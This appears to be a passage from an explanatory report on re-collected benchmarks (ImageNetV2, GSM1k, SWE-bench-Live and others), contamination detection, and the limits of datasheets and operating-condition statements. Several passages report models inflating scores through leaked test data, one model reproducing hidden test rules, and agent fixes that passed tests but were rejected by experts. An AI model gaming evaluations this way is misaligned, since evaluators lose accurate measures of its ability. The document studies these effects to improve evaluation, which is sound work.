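The workers and the procedure were the same for all four sets, so the large drops on Reddit and Amazon must come from the text. The team could not find out what in the text caused them. They compared the types of answer, the grammatical distance between question and passage, and the kind of reasoning each question needs. About 20% of the Reddit questions require general knowledge to connect different wordings, compared with 8% in SQuAD. Adjusting for each of these differences explained little or none of the drops. Some models trained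 on several question-answering datasets did better on Reddit and Amazon than their SQuAD scores predicted, but many others scored about as predicted.

### CoNLL-2003: the same news agency, 24 years later

CoNLL-2003 tests named-entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, organisations, places and other things in a text. Its test set consists of Reuters news articles, nearly all from 5 to 7 December 1996. For *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) built a new test set from Reuters articles published on the same dates in 2020.

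They split the text into words with the original software and drew articles at random until the total length matched that of the old test set. They labelled the articles themselves, with some from the old test set mixed in as a check. Their labels for the old articles matched the original labels with an F1 score of 95.5, about as well as the two of them agreed with each other (96.2).

The new test set does not match the old one in number of names. The old set has 1,617 mentions of people and the new one has 981, because the 1996 articles include tables of sports results, which are full of names. Leaving out the tables did not affect the findings.

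Liu and Ritter trained each of more than 20 models five times on the original training articles and averaged the scores. Most had already been trained on a large body of unlabelled text. The changes below are relative, so a fall from 90 to 81 is −10%.

| Model | Unlabelled text it had learned from | Change in F1 | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | Wikipedia to 2014 | −20.3% | −7 |
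| Flair | News to 2011, Wikipedia to 2014 | −5.6% | −7 |
| BERT-Large | Books to 2015, Wikipedia to 2018 | −2.0% | +3 |
| T5-Large | Web pages from 2019 | −0.6% | +11 |
| RoBERTa-Large | Books, news and web pages to 2019 | +0.6% | +3 |

Model rankings changed much more than on the image benchmarks. The slope of new score against old is 2.73, so models that were a little better on the old articles tended to be much better on the new ones. Overfitting would produce the opposite pattern. As a further check, Liu and Ritter pooled the original articles and randomly split them into new training and test sets. Nearly all the models did slightly better on this test set than on the old one, though this was only one random split.

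Liu and Ritter then varied the age of the unlabelled text. ELMo, a network that supplies a tagger with information about each word, was originally trained on news published between about 2007 and 2011. With that version, the tagger scored 92.4 on the old test articles and 87.1 on the new ones. When they retrained ELMo on news from 2016 to 2019, the tagger scored 92.1 and 90.8. The newer text removed three quarters of the drop and hardly changed the score on the old articles. Knowing how CoNLL-2003's articles were gathered and labelled would not have been enough to predict which version would work better in 2020.

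### What the cases without a drop have in common

The new Wikipedia questions and the lost MNIST digits came from the original sources, and the people who assembled them had few choices to make. The team that re-collected SQuAD had the code, the list of articles and the date, and chose articles at random. But for CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, people picked a small number of images from a large pool, and at least for ImageNetV2 that choice seems to account for most of the accuracy drop. Random selection leaves less room for a hidden preference. This is an inference from very few cases, which also differ in other ways.

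Careful sampling can limit the differences between two test sets, but it did not prevent large drops on CoNLL-2003. Liu and Ritter selected new articles at random from the same source as the originals, but the world had changed between 1996 and 2020, and older models did much worse on the new test set. The models whose scores held up were mostly large networks pretrained on broad and fairly recent text.

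### GSM1k: school mathematics for language models

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In 2024 the top language models solved more than 95% of its test problems, and many researchers suspected that some of the models had been trained on those problems. To test this, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They named ImageNetV2 as a major inspiration.

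They matched the new problems to the old ones in several steps:

1. They estimated how many calculation steps each GSM8K problem takes, and asked annotators for new problems in the same proportions.
2. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems of the required length and wrote a new one, without help from a language model.
3. Reviewers checked the problems, and other annotators solved them without seeing the answers. If the two answers differed, the team threw the problem out. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 survived this step and a final audit.
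4. The new answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than the old ones, so the team discarded problems until the sizes matched. This left 1,205.

The number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty, so they also tested the problems on people. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models released before GSM8K, or trained on data from before its release, also scored about the same on both sets, but they solved so few problems that this is only weak evidence that the sets are equally hard.

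The final version of the paper lists 63 models. Their results run from a drop of 8.0 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, to a gain of 3.8, for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Eleven models did better on the new problems. The differences are clearest between models with similar scores on the old ones:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.7 | 80.6 | 1.1 |
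| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 75.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 |

For a model that solves about 80% of the problems, chance can move the drop by about three points either way, so the small differences mean little. A six-point gap between two equally good models is harder to attribute to chance. GPT-4o stayed in first place, but Math-Shepherd fell from 12th to 20th.

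The Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every size, while the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lost hardly any. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the companies behind the best models may have filtered their training data more carefully, or that a strong enough model may solve new problems just as well even if it has seen the old ones. They lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model showed no drop and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

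To look for memorisation, they measured how probable each model finds the exact text of the GSM8K test problems. A model that has trained on a text usually gives it a higher probability. Models that did so also tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. (The paper's abstract presents 0.36 as the square of the correlation, but its detailed analysis gives it as the correlation itself, which is a weaker link.)

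Several models do not fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the test problems fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned them high probability but had almost no drop, even though their published training data contains a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked problems are only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on very similar problems, or overfitted adaptively by picking the version of a model that scored best on GSM8K.

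Some individual results depend on the prompt. Under the standard prompt, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL solved only 19% of the old problems and scored 3.1 points higher on the new ones. With a different set of worked examples, it solved 76% of the old problems and scored 6.4 points lower on the new ones. The same change shrank the drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 6.2 points to 2.3. The overall pattern across model families was similar under both prompts, but a drop measured with only one prompt is weak evidence about an individual model.

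*Benchmark Inflation* (2024), a smaller project, applied the idea to TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. It describes a new version of the "Misconceptions" category that passed four tests meant to tell it apart from the original, and uses it to measure how much the public benchmark overstates the scores of 20 models.

### SWE-bench-Live: fresh software problems

In SWE-bench, a model is given the code of a real software project and a report of a bug or missing feature, and has to change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes. The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 that seemed to be clear and have fair tests. This subset, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard measure of coding ability.

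A separate team at Microsoft (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,319 new tasks for *SWE-bench Goes Live!* from reports filed between January 2024 and April 2025. They kept the task format, the scoring and much of the original method for pairing each report with its fix. But they drew on 93 projects and automated the preparation and checking that people had done before.

The OpenHands agent with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of the new tasks under the same settings. The team tested 12 combinations of agent and model on a sample of the new tasks but reran only this one on both benchmarks, so the comparison can't show whether rankings held or whether different models dropped by similar amounts.

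The Microsoft team suspected overfitting to the old benchmark, partly because the agent did better on the 216 new tasks from SWE-bench's own projects (23.0%) than on the rest (18.9%), even though the other projects were generally smaller. That difference could be chance, since with so few tasks its margin of error is about six points. It also doesn't explain most of the drop, because 23.0% is still 20 points below the score on SWE-bench Verified.

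Selection is another likely cause. Engineers had removed unclear and unfair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but nobody did the same for the new set. Models' scores also differ widely between ImageNetV2's TopImages and the unfiltered Flickr candidates, with no leak involved. The size of the fix matters too. The agent solved 48% of the new tasks whose official fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix touched three or more files or over 100 lines. The success rate showed no clear trend over the five quarters, so newer problems were not harder as such.

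The old benchmark is contaminated, however. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company prompted its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to recall the tasks. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the wording for some of them.

OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved reliably, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests only accept a function named "get_annotation", which appears nowhere in the task. Tests like this increase the advantage a model gets from leaked solutions, because a correct function fails unless it has the same name as in the official fix. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

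*BenchChecker* (2026) gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect. It removed the tasks it classed as contaminated and recalculated the scores of the ten leading entries. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms, with falls of more than 20% on tasks that take an engineer one to four hours. After an 11.8% fall, the 43.2% score in the Microsoft experiment would still be about 38%, twice the score on the new tasks. The models were different, so this is only an indication, but it suggests that leaks explain a minor part of the 24-point difference. On Multi-SWE-bench, which covers other programming languages, the leading entries' scores fell by up to 55.9%.

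Fresh tasks do not always lower scores. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well on compiler bugs that programmers fixed after the models' release as on earlier ones. However, the later bugs may have been easier. Experts also rejected all the fixes that one of the two agents produced for them, even though those fixes had passed the tests.

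### How to tell a data shift from contamination

Suppose a model would score s on the old test if none of it had leaked. Let d(s) be the amount that any model of this skill loses because the new questions are different or harder, and let c be the points that this particular model gained from leaked questions. Its old score is s + c and its new score is s − d(s), so:

drop = d(s) + c

If no test questions leaked into training data, models of equal skill should drop by equal amounts, and a plot of new scores against old ones should form a narrow line or curve, as it did for ImageNetV2. If questions leaked to only some models, those models should fall below the line formed by the others. The GSM1k results look more like the second case, because many strong models score about the same on both tests while some others score much lower on the new one.

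SQuAD has a public development set and a secret test set. Miller and colleagues found that the models scored almost the same on both, except for three, which had trained on the development set.

In a small experiment in *CoEval* (2026), researchers trained a small language model to memorise 200 public science questions, which it then answered perfectly. On 100 fresh questions it scored 74%, a drop of 26 points. A model that had not been trained on the public questions scored 62.5% on them and 53% on the fresh ones, so about ten points of the drop came from harder questions and the other 16 from memorisation.

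*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test. The test scores a group of reference models on the original benchmark and a similar one, then fits a smooth curve that predicts the original score from the similar one. In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the similar benchmark, so the curve predicts 37% on the original. The model actually scores 72% on the original, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. Effective robustness uses the same idea in reverse, predicting the new score from the original.

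When Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately contaminated models, the test detected 98% of those whose memorised skill did not carry over to new questions, compared with 71% for the best earlier method. The test needs no access to the training data. But it treats a model as contaminated when its score does not carry over to similar questions, so it would also flag a model that someone had only tuned to the benchmark.

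Without clean reference models, a harder test can be mistaken for evidence of leaked questions. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, studied reworded versions of four benchmarks. On HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most sensible ending for a passage, even clean models lost about 21 points because the rewording had made the questions harder for all models. Judging by the drop alone would have flagged every model as contaminated.

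### Where the comparison fails

If leaks have raised every model's score by the same amount, c is the same for all of them and can't be distinguished from the effect of a harder test. This is plausible because many developers train on similar collections of web pages. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that one such collection contained 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and 32.6% of those in the science test ARC-Challenge.

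Xiao and Cheng found that 47 public language models kept almost the same order when reworded questions replaced the originals, with a rank correlation of 0.997. When they added a model trained heavily on the GSM8K test questions, it fell 17 places on the reworded ones, so the method can detect a leak that favours one model. They conclude that contamination among the public models is mostly shared, which inflates scores but leaves rankings intact. Their method can't confirm that this shared contamination exists because, as they acknowledge, it can't detect leaks that help all models equally. The results would be the same if hardly anything had leaked. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

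The number of models counted as contaminated also depends on the rule. Dekoninck and colleagues reported high levels of contamination in several popular models, including some from the Mistral, Llama and Yi families. Xiao and Cheng reused that team's released responses, but to count as contaminated, a model had to stand out on both reworded and newly generated questions. Only three of 188 combinations of model and benchmark met this rule, two for versions of Qwen and one for Yi.

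A change in the data can also affect equally good models very differently, which looks like contamination when there is none. The two versions of ELMo were 0.3 points apart on the 1996 news articles and 3.7 apart on those from 2020. The gap grew because the older version had learned from older news, but the four scores alone could suggest that it had seen the test set. XLNet's unusual loss on *New York Times* articles is a similar case. Re-collection works best as a test for contamination when the new questions are so close to the old ones that such differences between models hardly matter, and it is difficult to know when that is true.

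The absence of a drop also doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on the test questions. A leak can only raise the score on questions the model would otherwise get wrong, so a model that can already solve 95% of a test can gain at most five percentage points, however much of the test has leaked. A developer can hide a leak by training on reworded questions. In Xiao and Cheng's experiments, models trained this way passed the comparison between original and reworded questions, and only newly generated questions revealed the leak.

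### Searching for the leaked text itself

Because scores leave many questions unanswered, some researchers check whether a model's output contains test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides the newest evidence of this kind, from four publicly available base models, which are language models trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained further as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of these had been in the input.

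ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. The researchers then marked every reproduced question as wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points.

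Marking every reproduced problem wrong is a severe correction, because it also removes credit for problems the model could have solved without a leak. Accuracy on only the problems it did not reproduce is a gentler measure, and it can be calculated from the published figures. On GSM8K, ERNIE scored 91.2% and reproduced 80.1% of the problems. With those marked wrong, it scored 17.2%. All of that came from the remaining 19.9% of problems, so it solved 17.2/19.9, or about 86%, of them.

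| Benchmark | Reproduced | Normal score | Reproduced questions marked wrong | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | about 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | about 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86% |

On this reading, the leak may have added about five points on GSM8K, not 74, and hardly anything on the other two. These estimates may be too low, because the search counts only word-for-word copies and the model may have seen the remaining questions too. So a leak of almost an entire test could inflate the score by a lot or a little, and only testing the model on new questions could show which.

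*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also includes a test on altered questions. Two newer models attempted 89 coding tasks in their original form and with small changes to the requirements or the starting code. On the altered tasks, the success rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% (13.3 points), and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% (15.8 points). The paper treats this as a sign that models have adapted to familiar tasks. But both models dropped by similar amounts and kept their order, which would also happen if the altered tasks were harder, and two models are too few to fit a trend between original and altered scores.

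The evidence against Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger on another coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. While working on the tasks, it wrote what seemed to be rules from the hidden tests in 9 of 63 cases, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In a task about harmonising a melody, it listed the exact vocal ranges that the tests check, which are not in the instructions.

Scale AI at first kept GSM1k private so that models would not be trained on it, but promised to publish the problems by June 2025 at the latest. A language model trained after their release may have seen both versions of the test, in which case comparing its two scores would no longer reveal a leak.

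## What do the drops imply for written statements of where a model works?

The drops show that a written list of conditions doesn't determine how accurate a model will be when those conditions hold. Two sets of photographs can fit the same list, and a classifier can still score 11 points lower on one than on the other. The lists people write leave out things that greatly affect accuracy, though this doesn't prove that no list could be good enough.

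A statement of operating conditions, also called an operating envelope, describes in writing the inputs a model should work on. One for an ImageNet classifier might specify photographs from Flickr that show one of 1,000 listed kinds of object, with clutter allowed and drawings excluded. Readers often see such a statement next to a test score and take the score as a forecast of the model's accuracy on any inputs that fit the description.

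### The argument in four steps

1. A statement of operating conditions lists attributes that its author could think of and put into words, such as the source of the pictures and the classes they show.
2. Two datasets can both satisfy every item on the list.
3. The same model can have clearly different accuracy on the two, as the ImageNet models did on the original validation images and ImageNetV2.
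4. If the listed attributes determined accuracy, the two scores would match apart from chance. Accuracy must therefore depend on something the list omits.

Step 2 needs a qualification. People uploaded the ImageNetV2 pictures to Flickr later than the original ones, so a list that included upload dates would distinguish the two sets. But a statement that covered only photographs from before July 2012 would be useless to anyone classifying new pictures.

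Step 3 relies on the evidence that overfitting explains little of the drop. If overfitting had caused the drop, the list might be adequate and the old score might be too high.

The conclusion applies to particular lists and models. Scores barely changed on the lost MNIST digits and SQuAD's new Wikipedia questions. A description that names a fixed source and a random method of sampling from it may therefore be good enough, but a model's users rarely get their inputs that way.

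Adding percentages to the list makes it stricter but leaves another gap. Suppose a statement specifies that half of the pictures show night scenes and half show small objects. A model gets 95% of the pictures right, except for small objects at night, where it gets only 55%. If the two attributes are unrelated, a quarter of the pictures show small objects at night:

0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 55% = 85%

If all the small objects appear in night scenes, half of the pictures are of the difficult kind:

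0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 55% = 75%

Both datasets match the list exactly. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026) raises this problem for a collection of Korean personas and recommends that a dataset's documentation distinguish the individual statistics its makers sampled from the combinations nobody validated.

### How far off was the forecast for ResNet-152?

ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original ImageNet images, with a 95% confidence interval of 77.9% to 78.7%. Someone who read that score beside the list of conditions would expect a score within about 0.4 points of it on other photographs that meet those conditions. Recht and colleagues measured 67.0% on ImageNetV2, with an interval of 66.1% to 67.9%.

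The forecast was off by 11.3 points, 28 times its stated margin. The nearest ends of the two intervals are 10 points apart. A user who had planned for about one error in five pictures would have had one in three.

The interval is valid, but it covers only sampling error within one population. Readers can't tell from the list which population their own pictures resemble.

Newer models have smaller drops, but the drops are still much larger than the sampling margin. The zero-shot drop for Meta's PE-core G is about 17 times its sampling margin of 0.3 points.

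### Can the missing factor simply go on the list?

Annotator agreement seems to explain most of the ImageNetV2 drop, so a written statement of where the model works may only need one more line about it. This would be a good fix if users could check annotator agreement in advance, as they can check whether a picture is a photograph or a drawing.

Users can't tell an image's selection frequency from the image alone, because it has one only after a group of people have judged it. Someone must also ask those people about a particular class, such as "nail", and so must already suspect what the image shows. Users who collected these judgments for every image would have little need for a classifier, since people would already be identifying what the images show.

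The figure also depends on who judges the images. The original ImageNet images had an average selection frequency of 71% with one group of workers and 85% with another, so "selection frequency above 0.7" could mean different things in two documents. A program might estimate agreement from the picture alone, but we would then have to check whether its accuracy holds on new pictures.

The reply works better for whole collections than for single images. A company could have annotators judge a few hundred of its own pictures, mixed with benchmark pictures, to find out whether its own tend to get fewer votes. This would be useful, but it requires testing new data, which a reader can't do with the document alone. It would also miss whatever causes the 3.6 points that selection frequency doesn't explain.

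### Does it matter that part of the drop is a measurement artefact?

If noise in the votes caused all but 3.6 points of the average drop, the rest is about nine times ResNet-152's stated margin, instead of 28 times. That estimate is uncertain by 1.5 points either way, so the ratio could be between about 5 and 13.

It is a serious objection to the claim that models fail on images equivalent to the old ones, but a much weaker one to the written list, because the harder images that noise added still fit the list.

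A user who gathers pictures according to the list won't match them to anybody's votes, with or without bias. The pictures could easily be as hard as those in ImageNetV2, or much easier. Accuracy on the three ImageNetV2 test sets differed by up to 14 points, although all three fit the list. The uncorrected drop is therefore more relevant to a reader of the statement.

### Are comparisons between models still safe?

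Model rankings hardly changed on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, so someone choosing between two ordinary image classifiers can mostly trust the old scores. But a statement of operating conditions is supposed to help people decide whether a model is accurate enough to use at all. People can't tell that from a ranking, because even the best available model may make too many mistakes.

The regular pattern helps a little in predicting absolute accuracy. If a user tests one standard ImageNet model on their own pictures and its accuracy drops by 0.35 probits, the accuracy of other standard models will probably drop by a similar amount. The user still has to collect and label some pictures to measure the first drop.

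Old scores are a poorer guide elsewhere, as the tumour-detection models showed on slides from a new hospital.

On small test sets, the original ranking may be doubtful even before anyone collects new data. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, rebuilt a published method for finding blur, folds, pen marks and air bubbles on microscope slides. The original paper reported F1 scores, which balance missed defects against false alarms, of 0.784 for the method and 0.762 for its rival GrandQC. In the reconstruction, GrandQC led by 0.755 to 0.688. With only 24 test slides, neither lead is large enough to rule out chance.

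### If people lose little, has anything changed?

Trained people lost less than one point on the new ImageNet images, which suggests that the task is the same and the new images are fair. This weakens the explanation that models did worse because the new images were too hard for anyone. It also strengthens the argument about written lists.

The people who write and read these statements judge whether two sets of pictures are of the same kind by the differences that matter to people. The listed conditions come close to determining how accurate a trained person with enough time would be. A classifier may depend on differences that neither the writer nor the reader would notice, so the list can seem complete to both and still omit something that affects the classifier's accuracy.

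### What datasheets and model cards cover

Datasheets for datasets and model cards serve, in part, as statements of operating conditions. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets by analogy with the data sheets that come with electronic components. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a datasheet covers a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, labelling, intended and out-of-scope uses, distribution and maintenance. Model cards do a similar job for models. Neither format requires anyone to test a model on newly collected data.

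A datasheet for ImageNet could have recorded the search settings and the vote thresholds, but probably not the proportion of great white sharks in its photos that were alive.

*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) reports an audit in which two reviewers checked the public documentation of 16 evaluation resources against six criteria. The documentation was less consistent in two areas, information about annotators and assumptions about locale.

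Even with good documentation, readers can put too much trust in an unreliable part of a dataset, because documentation usually describes the dataset as a whole. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) gives the example of XTREMESPEECH, which covers four countries and has otherwise exemplary documentation. In a Kenyan portion of the data, agreement between annotators had a kappa of only 0.13, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

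Documentation forms often have no field for routine processing steps. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), which is about the text used to train language models, cites a review of dataset-documentation tools. The review found no tool with fields for how a processing pipeline extracts its text.

For automated vehicles, the corresponding document describes an operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving system's makers intend it to operate. These typically include road types, speeds, weather and time of day. The same argument could apply, since two sets of drives might both fit "dry motorways in daylight" but differ in how often the sun is low or the lane markings are worn. The ImageNet results can't show how much such differences would affect a driving system, which has different sensors and training data.

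### What US medical device rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires separate test data for some medical software, and in a non-binding draft it recommends collecting such data at different places. The requirement is in a Federal Register order, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), which took effect in June 2026. The order covers one type of device, software that uses machine learning to take measurements from medical images and has a plan for later modifications.

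The maker must test the software on data independent of the data used for training and development. The test data must include enough cases from each important subgroup to calculate accuracy and a confidence interval for that subgroup. Examples of subgroups are patients who also have another disease and images from a certain kind of equipment.

The labelling must describe the patient population in which the maker validated the device, the compatible imaging hardware and protocols, and situations where the device may fail, such as poor image quality. It must also summarise the test results and the characteristics of the test data. A reader therefore gets a list of conditions and some evidence of how accuracy varies within those conditions.

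However, the word "independent" can be read loosely. The original CIFAR-10 test images were separate from the training images, but they came from the same collection, and accuracy on them did not indicate the later drop. Testing each subgroup helps only with differences that someone has thought to name.

The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is more specific. It recommends that test data generally come from different clinical sites than the development data and that developers have no access to the test data. It also asks makers to name the sites, give the collection dates and assess how much clinicians' judgements vary where those judgements define the correct answers.

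Separate test sites matter, the FDA explains, because a model can learn features peculiar to one scanner or clinic, or treat a ruler in a photograph as a sign of melanoma. If the test data contain the same clue, the model will appear to work and the shortcut will be hard to detect. Data from another site may not contain the clue, so testing on them may expose a dependence that nobody had listed.

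Testing at one new site adds only one more dataset that fits the description, and accuracy may differ again at the next site. But even a single outside test has been uncommon in research. Moutselos and Maglogiannis cite an audit of 160 studies of pathology algorithms published between 2019 and 2021, only 16 of which tested an algorithm on an independent group of patients.

### What 2026 audits found missing from published protocols

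A single unstated step can change a result substantially. The published description of the microscope-slide method explains in detail how to process the results, but omits how to restrict them to areas that contain tissue. Any working version must include this step, because false alarms on the empty background would otherwise dominate the results.

Moutselos and Maglogiannis used a filter based on colour saturation and brightness, which excluded 41.4% of the out-of-focus areas from scoring but only 2.6% of the air bubbles. Blur makes tissue paler and less colourful, so the filter often classified blurred tissue as background. The method found 89% of the blurred area that remained, but only 53% of all the blurred area on the slides. Two teams could follow the published description exactly and report figures 36 points apart if only one of them counted the excluded areas.

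Choosing a different threshold would not solve this. Moutselos and Maglogiannis argue that blurring changes the properties that any simple filter of this kind relies on. Before running anything, they recommend asking whether an unstated step depends on a property that the thing being measured also affects.

A protocol can also describe an experiment that nobody ran. Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, examined the archived files of a project that compared how well AI models write chest X-ray reports. The project was meant to compare two prompts, A and B, but according to the preserved code, a programming error sent the Claude model a third prompt in all 60 of its calls. The file names still recorded A and B. The models also received four of the 30 X-rays with black and white reversed.

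Kozłowski withdrew the benchmark's claims about performance and prompts because they relied on a comparison that had never been made, which recalculation could not fix. The audit also notes that model cards and datasheets describe intended systems and datasets, so a careful author could fill one in honestly without discovering this kind of error.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Recht and colleagues suggest that creators of future datasets release their collection code, give annotators a standard test, and keep an extra test set hidden for several years. Of the three, releasing code has the best evidence.

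Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tried to reproduce a result for LeWorldModel, which learns to predict what will happen in a simulated environment and plans with those predictions. The task is to move a point to a goal in two rooms joined by a door. The original paper reports success on about 87% of goals.

The paper's appendix and the released configuration file specify different tests:

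| | Paper's appendix | Released configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 100 frames | 25 frames |
| Steps allowed | 150 | 50 |
| Success rate of the original trained model | 14.0% | 84.0% |

Only the configuration file comes close to the published figure. The appendix specifies a random starting point, but no recording in the released data is longer than 101 frames, so a goal 100 frames ahead leaves only one possible start.

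Four other necessary choices, including how to scale the pixel values, appear in the source code but not in the configuration files. When Singh followed the configuration files alone, the part of the model that makes predictions did not learn properly. After Singh corrected the four choices, a newly trained model reached 94% of goals. This result comes from one task with 50 trials per test, but it shows that released code can preserve decisions that a paper and its configuration files omit.

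Researchers collected SQuAD's new Wikipedia questions with the original code, and the drop on them was small. This is also encouraging, although the drop may have been small for other reasons. Code helps less when the release is incomplete. The public archive that Kozłowski examined had outdated results and lacked the files needed to resolve contradictions between its model names.

No one seems to have published a trial of a standard annotator test. The two groups of workers who judged the ImageNet images produced different selection frequencies on the same original images, revealing a difference between the groups that no written instruction would have revealed. This indirectly supports using such a test, but detecting a difference doesn't make the new group judge images as the old one did.

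The lost MNIST digits accidentally served as something like a hidden test set, and they made overfitting much easier to measure. A similar reserve for ImageNet would have settled much of the debate about overfitting. But it would not have revealed the factor missing from the written description, because its images would have gone through the same selection as the original ones. Models could score equally well on the public and hidden sets and still lose 11 points on photographs collected by another team.

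Finding out how much a description leaves open requires varying the choices it doesn't mention. Recht and colleagues suggest building several versions of a test set with different annotation processes, much as they did with the three ImageNetV2 sets. Moutselos and Maglogiannis similarly propose listing the unstated steps, carrying out each one in at least two reasonable ways, and reporting how much the results differ overall and for each subgroup.

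A simple calculation shows why several small test sets can be more informative than one large one. Suppose that a model's true accuracy varies among the populations that fit a description, with a standard deviation of τ. With k test sets of n images, each from a different population, the standard error of the model's average accuracy is:

√((τ² + p(1 − p)/n)/k)

Here p is the accuracy, about 0.78 for ResNet-152. If τ is 5 percentage points, a single set of 50,000 images gives a standard error of 5.0 points, and almost all of that comes from the choice of population. Ten sets of 500 images, a tenth as many in total, give a standard error of 1.7 points. Their scores also show how widely accuracy varies, so the statement could give a realistic range instead of a margin of 0.4 points.

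The value of τ is only an illustration. The formula also assumes that the test sets differ from one another about as much as users' data will, but ten sets that one team gathers from Flickr in the same year will probably differ less.
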